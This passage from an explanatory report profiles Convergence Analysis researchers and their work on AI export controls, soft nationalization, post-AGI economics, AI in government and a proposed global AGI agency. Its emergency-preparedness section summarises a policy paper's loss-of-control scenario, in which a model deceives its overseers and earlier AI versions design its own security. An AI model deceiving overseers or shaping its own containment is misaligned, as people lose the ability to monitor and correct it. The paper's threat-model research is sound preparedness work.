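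The problem he wanted to solve was still there two years later. In June 2025, researchers were again asking BIS to make companies notify it of advanced chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several export control bills with support from both parties, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop companies from diverting American chips to China by verifying where the chips are. This would give the government some of the same information as a registry, but it would rely on technical checks, which Cheng had thought people could bypass.

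Even a registry that worked perfectly would be only as useful as the export controls behind it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further.

### Soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024), Cheng and Katzke predicted that as AI became more capable, national security concerns would push the US government to take more and more control of the leading AI companies. They thought it would combine many policy tools and add new ones as the pressure grew. It would take over a company completely only as a last resort, they argued, because these tools could get it nearly everything it wanted.

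They wrote partly to counter the idea of a new Manhattan Project, which they considered an unrealistic model for an industry that already had more than $1 trillion of private funding. They also distinguished control from ownership. A government might decide who can use AI for weapons or cyberattacks without owning any shares, and still leave ordinary commercial products alone. They presented all this as a forecast and did not endorse it.

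Events in early 2026 partly fit the forecast. The US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI, the kind of national security dispute that Cheng and Katzke expected to drive the process. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the clash drew public attention to the question of nationalization, and the United States and China are increasing government oversight of AI.

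The pressure was uneven, though. The Trump administration had so far held back on significant new curbs when the House committee approved its export control bills in April, Bloomberg Law reported. The bills also targeted the flow of technology to China rather than how American companies run their business at home.

The forecast is hard to test because almost any new government measure counts as soft nationalization. It would be wrong only if the government took over a company or largely left the industry alone. The distinction between ownership and control is more useful. The dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use AI, and a government can win or lose such a dispute without owning any part of the company.

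### Threshold 2030 and the AGI Social Contract

If the government controls AI companies without owning them, the profits still go to private shareholders. Cheng had already written about universal basic income in May 2024, and after *Soft Nationalization* the economics of AI became his main subject.

The turning point was the Threshold 2030 conference, which Convergence and the forecasting platform Metaculus held on 30 and 31 October 2024. Convergence reported 25 expert attendees in its annual review and 30 in its conference summary, *Threshold 2030*. They came from AI companies, universities, intergovernmental organisations and elsewhere. They worked through the three scenarios in three kinds of exercise: worldbuilding, in which they described what the economy would look like in a given scenario; causal modelling, in which they worked out which economic factors would drive which others;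 and forecasting.

Cheng, Bullock, McKernon and others published the results in February 2025, in a report with about 80 pages of analysis and more than 100 pages of the participants' own writing. Fixing the scenario makes it easier to see why experts disagree. Otherwise, two economists might predict different wages for 2030 only because they expect different progress in AI. But the answers are conditional, so a reader given a forecast of wages in a world with very capable AI still has to decide how likely that world is.

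The institute concluded that post-AGI economic policy was badly neglected, but overstated this by saying that no organisations were working on improving economic outcomes after AGI. FIG's *AI Policy*, the page for a research fellowship in spring 2025, lists Cheng's project beside two others on the economics of AI, led by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind. Those two projects were about measuring and projecting AI's effects, while Cheng's was about what governments should do. Each of his fellows would spend about twelve weeks on a paper about one economic policy. Convergence also recruited junior researchers through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, and Cheng later said he had guided thirty fellows.

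His essay *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* set out the reasoning in April 2025. Most people exchange work for income, security and opportunity. AGI could weaken this exchange by replacing people in a wide range of cognitive jobs. The wealth it creates would go mainly to owners of capital, while workers would lose bargaining power and governments would lose tax revenue. Cheng did not think this was inevitable, and called for reforms to taxation, redistribution, corporate governance and public infrastructure. He invited economists and political theorists to propose specific policies.

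The argument depends on whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly makes them more productive. New technology has often done both, and displaced workers have found other jobs. AGI could be different because it could do the new jobs as well. In March 2025, Cheng wrote a post about jobs AGI might not be able to do, because they would be very hard to automate. Pay could fall even in those jobs if millions of people who had lost office work competed for them.

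### Where they went

Cheng became Director of Research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that aims to share the economic benefits of advanced AI with everyone. He took the AGI Social Contract with him and still leads it, according to his forum profile, *Deric Cheng*. The fellowship page shows he was at Convergence in early 2025, and his April essay is the last work that connects him with the institute. The earliest firmly dated evidence of his new job is a podcast interview from 27 January 2026, *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)* (Docker, 2026). He most likely moved in mid-2025, when Convergence expected to run out of money.

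His later arguments continue those of the April essay. In the interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he discussed "superstar" firms that capture most of the gains from AI, new forms of tax and welfare, and a long-term future in which economic security no longer depends on having a job. In an article of 11 December 2025, listed on AI Frontiers' *Deric Cheng*, he extended the argument to poorer countries. Hundreds of millions of people have escaped poverty as their countries climbed a "development ladder", typically by selling cheap labour to richer countries and then moving into better-paid work. If AI does the low-paid work more cheaply, poorer countries lose the first steps of that path. This is a harder problem than unemployment in a rich country, because the United States could tax its AI companies and pay its own citizens, while a country that has lost its call centres cannot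 easily tax profits made in California.

McKernon's path is much less clear. He wrote about British AI policy in 2023, then worked on the regulatory review, the model registry and some of AI Clarity's research. The Threshold 2030 report of 24 February 2025 is his last dated work for Convergence in Cheng's list of their joint publications, though he may have stayed longer. Glasser, whose main documented work is the model registry report of October 2024, is also hard to trace. Neither that report nor the institute's 2024 review names a later post for either of them.

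## Justin Bullock and Christopher DiCarlo: public administration and public education

Bullock and DiCarlo came to Convergence from universities and kept their academic ties while working there. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short profile *Justin Bullock*, Bullock had been a tenured professor at Texas A&M University's school of government before he became an affiliate associate professor at the University of Washington. He studied public administration, or how government offices work, and had specialised in what happens when software takes over part of that work.

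DiCarlo is a philosopher. He has a doctorate in the philosophy of science and ethics from the University of Waterloo and has taught at universities in Toronto since 1998, according to The Org's *Christopher DiCarlo*. He has also been a visiting scholar at Harvard and has written *So You Think You Can Think?*, a book on critical thinking.

### A handbook older than the job

Bullock's largest project was *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which he edited with six other scholars. It has 49 chapters by 75 contributors, including the economist Anton Korinek and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Convergence Analysis listed the handbook among its October 2024 publications but noted that work on it began in 2020.

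That was about three years before Bullock's name first appeared on a Convergence post, in September 2023. The post cited the handbook's introduction as a 2023 text, and by May 2024 Bullock was citing another chapter with its page numbers. So most of the writing and editing probably happened before he joined, and Convergence can share credit only for the last stage.

Bullock brought with him a second project, a LessWrong series about how people lose control to their organisations and machines. He had been posting chapters since November 2021 and had reached chapter nine by the end of 2022.

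### AI in government offices

At Convergence, Bullock co-wrote the AI Clarity agenda, the essay on theories of victory and the Threshold 2030 report, but he also kept writing for scholars of public administration. In 2024 he and Yu-Che Chen, another of the handbook's editors, published *The brave new world of AI*, a five-page editorial in which they complained that little research on AI in government looked ahead. Earlier studies had found that AI sometimes makes public agencies more efficient, effective and fair, and sometimes does the opposite. Bullock and Chen wanted their colleagues to prepare for AI agents that would do whole jobs inside an agency. Bullock had been calling such agents "artificial bureaucrats" since 2020.

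This changes an old debate in the field about how much discretion, or freedom to decide individual cases, software leaves to human officials. If the software is itself a kind of official, an agency has to decide which roles to give it, where it belongs in the hierarchy, and who answers for its mistakes. If an AI agent refuses someone a disability benefit, for example, the applicant needs a reason they can dispute, and the person who hears the appeal must understand the decision well enough to overturn it. Bullock and Chen expected this to get harder as AI agents improve, because officials may defer to them more. They also worried about the gap between agencies that can afford good systems and those that can't. The editorial is almost entirely a list of questions and doesn't propose an agency design that would solve these problems.

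In October 2024 Bullock and Swati Srivastava moved from single agencies to international politics in an essay on digital sovereignty, which is a state's control over the digital systems its society depends on. They argued that AI was changing how governments and large companies exercise power across borders. They expected companies to cooperate and compete with states at the same time, rather than replace them. The later clash between Anthropic and the US Department of War is a fair example. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper on national autonomy, cites the essay.

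### Emergencies

Bullock also studied whether the US government could cope if an AI system suddenly became a threat to national security. He co-wrote *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) with Akash Wasil of Georgetown University, the independent researcher Everett Smith, and Katzke. The paper examines three such threats: loss of control, theft of a powerful model, and biological weapons made with the help of AI.

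They wrote a scenario for each threat and then asked how the government would find out and what it could do. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research about tenfold. The company fears its competitors, so it lets the model run much of the research, although tests show that the model can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it. Soon the researchers no longer understand many of the experiments, and earlier versions of the AI have designed most of the security around it. In the theft scenario, a more careful company decides to pause. A foreign power then steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, probably with help from an insider. In the bioweapons scenario, a company trusts its safeguards and publishes the weights of a dangerous model, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards.

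Nobody can recall a model once other people have copies of its weights. For theft and bioweapons, Wasil and colleagues therefore concentrated on prevention.

They found weaknesses at three stages:

- **Detection.** President Biden's executive order required developers to report the results of safety tests, but it did not require them to run any. A company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test had no duty to tell anyone.
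- **Escalation.** An official who received a warning might not know whom to pass it to. A senior official might also fail to see why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem at all.
- **Response.** Officials had only recently begun to consider many of these scenarios, and the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover risks from AI.

Most of the ten recommendations come from other dangerous industries. Government staff would regularly interview employees at AI companies, as inspectors do in aviation, and some auditors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. A new office would write emergency plans, the government would run drills, and a hotline would have staff who could recognise an AI emergency.

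The findings on detection are the best supported, because anyone can check what an executive order leaves out. The response is harder to judge from outside, since the government may have unpublished plans. The proposed interviews would have cost little and would not have required agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. But they would have depended on employees speaking frankly about their employer, so they would have worked much better alongside legal protection for whistleblowers, which Wasil and colleagues also suggested. Trump later revoked Biden's order, which removed the reporting rules they had called a useful first step.

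If AI research did start to accelerate out of control, they expected the United States to nationalize AI development and seek an agreement with China. A month later, in *Soft Nationalization*, Katzke and Cheng called a complete takeover a last resort. The two forecasts are compatible, since the first is about an emergency and the second about gradually rising pressure. But together they suggest that a government could go from partial control to ownership very quickly.

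### A single agency for AGI

Bullock himself proposed international control. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) describes a world that has built a single AGI and put a global agency in charge of it. Convergence listed the paper among its January 2025 publications as *A Global AGI Agency*, but Bullock was the sole author and another think tank, the Global Governance Institute, published it. A $15,000 grant paid for the work, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024) lists that grant under his University of Washington affiliation.

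The original plan was a partnership between leading AI companies and a coalition of the United States, the European Union and China. The United Nations and the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, would host it. The finished report kept these two hosts and specified what kind of AGI the agency should have. Bullock preferred an "open agency", which divides planning and action among parts that people can inspect and direct separately, to a "unitary agent", a single system that makes plans and acts on them by itself. He argued that an open agency would be safer, more transparent and easier to control. The idea is close to Drexler's picture of many narrow AI services. Bullock also wanted ways for the public to use the AGI and to hold the international agency accountable.

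He called the scenario idealized and listed ten challenges, including international cooperation, the concentration of power and resistance from companies. The first two are the most serious. The scenario begins after the world has ended up with only one AGI, which is the hardest part to achieve. Katzke and Futerman explained that same month why a state would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival. That fear is a good reason to want a shared agency, but it would also make governments reluctant to give up their own projects. And if the agency did hold the only AGI, nobody outside it would have a comparable system to resist it with. Its accountability rules would have to work almost perfectly, and Bullock listed their limitations as one of the ten challenges.

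### From machine evolution to *Building a God*

Bullock and DiCarlo first worked together on *Machine Evolution* (2023), an essay written with McKernon that continued Bullock's LessWrong series. The three argued that machines change over generations in ways that resemble the evolution of living things. New phones inherit screens and microchips from older ones. A design change is like a mutation, and a smart television recombines a television with a computer. Buyers and engineers select what survives, as breeders do with dogs. The essay's main claim is about a possible next stage, "technoselection", in which machines increasingly shape the design of later machines. The three thought this stage was probably near and that people were gradually losing control of their machines.

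A reader objected that evolution is slow and blind, trying many changes that a designer would reject at once, whereas engineers improve machine learning deliberately. One author conceded that the comparison was inexact and said this was why they wrote of "artificial" rather than natural selection. The essay had already listed several differences, for example that engineers can revive a forgotten idea, while a lost gene returns only if it mutates into existence again.

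The reply answers the objection, but the analogy then adds little. Once selection is deliberate, almost any change in technology fits the scheme after the fact, so the scheme predicts very little. The claim that machines will help to design better machines is much stronger, but it doesn't depend on the analogy with biology. Qureshi later made the same claim, calling it recursive improvement.

The magazine version, *Machine Evolution* in Humanist Perspectives, ends more hopefully, with people still able to insist on safe AI under human control. It also has a passage about "building such gods" and keeping them contained, the image DiCarlo used for his book's title.

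DiCarlo's *Building a God*, published in January 2025, is a 352-page introduction for general readers. The first part explains AI and the second is about what people can do. He argues that AI is likely to surpass human intelligence and could bring great benefits, especially in medicine, but that companies are developing it for profit and governments are competing over it. He wants strong international rules and considers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In an interview with the broadcaster Andrew Keen for *Keen On*, he argued that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it could destroy humanity without anyone deciding to use it.

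Publishers Weekly reviewed DiCarlo's *Building a God* unfavourably. The reviewer called the book scattered, with long detours into basic ethics and logic and block quotations on nearly every page. The reviewer thought DiCarlo made sound criticisms of plans to program "human values" into AI, such as the question of whose values count, but offered no better alternative. The reviewer also complained that he did not explain how an AI might become conscious and disobey its ethical instructions.

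The last complaint matters less than it seems, because a system does not have to be conscious to pursue a goal that its makers did not intend. *Machine Evolution* had made a similar point about technoselection. The detours may also suit readers who have never studied ethics. The missing alternative is a bigger problem, because an international inspectorate would need some standard of safe behaviour to enforce, and AI has nothing as simple to measure as the uranium that the IAEA measures.

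### Reach and understanding

The book was one part of AI Awareness. DiCarlo's podcast, *All Thinks Considered*, consists of long interviews about AI and other social questions. Its guests included Peter Singer, Steven Pinker, and AI researchers such as Steve Omohundro and Robert Trager. AI Awareness also ran two introductory courses on AI ethics with Toronto Metropolitan University and its Life Institute, along with public lectures on AI and the future of humanity.

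Besides the 23 podcast episodes, Convergence Analysis reported coverage in ten major media outlets, more than 200 newsletter subscriptions and over 184,000 views on TikTok. In one place it called the views "viewers", but one person can account for several views. A view can also last only a few seconds, so the subscriptions are a better sign of lasting interest.

These numbers all measure reach. The programme was meant to improve public understanding of AI risk. To measure this, the institute would have needed something like a short test before and after a course, or a survey of listeners some months later, but it reported no such results. It wrote that its work had "confirmed" that the public was curious but poorly informed about AI, which does not show whether the audience learned anything. The courses were the best opportunity to find out, since the same people came back and a teacher could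 question them.

### Where they went

Bullock became vice president of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns on AI policy in the United States. He most likely moved in 2025. ARI's *Team* page doesn't give his start date, but the last Convergence post on his LessWrong page is the Threshold 2030 report of 24 February 2025. He also teaches at Texas A&M and is a non-resident fellow of the Global Governance Institute.

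Bullock's new job at ARI is closer to lawmaking. At Convergence, he could recommend emergency drills but relied on officials to read the paper. ARI employs former senior aides to Democratic and Republican senators, who know how to turn a recommendation into a bill. Noah Frank, a policy analyst at ARI, is a former Convergence research fellow, and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the model registry report, is on ARI's advisory board.

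It is less clear whether DiCarlo left. The Org lists him as a senior researcher and ethicist at Convergence, but the entry is undated and, like Day's in the same directory, may be out of date. He was certainly at the institute when the book came out in January 2025, and in March the institute was still planning his book tour, but this doesn't show whether he stayed after June, when the money was due to run out. His university teaching in Toronto began almost twenty years before Convergence did.
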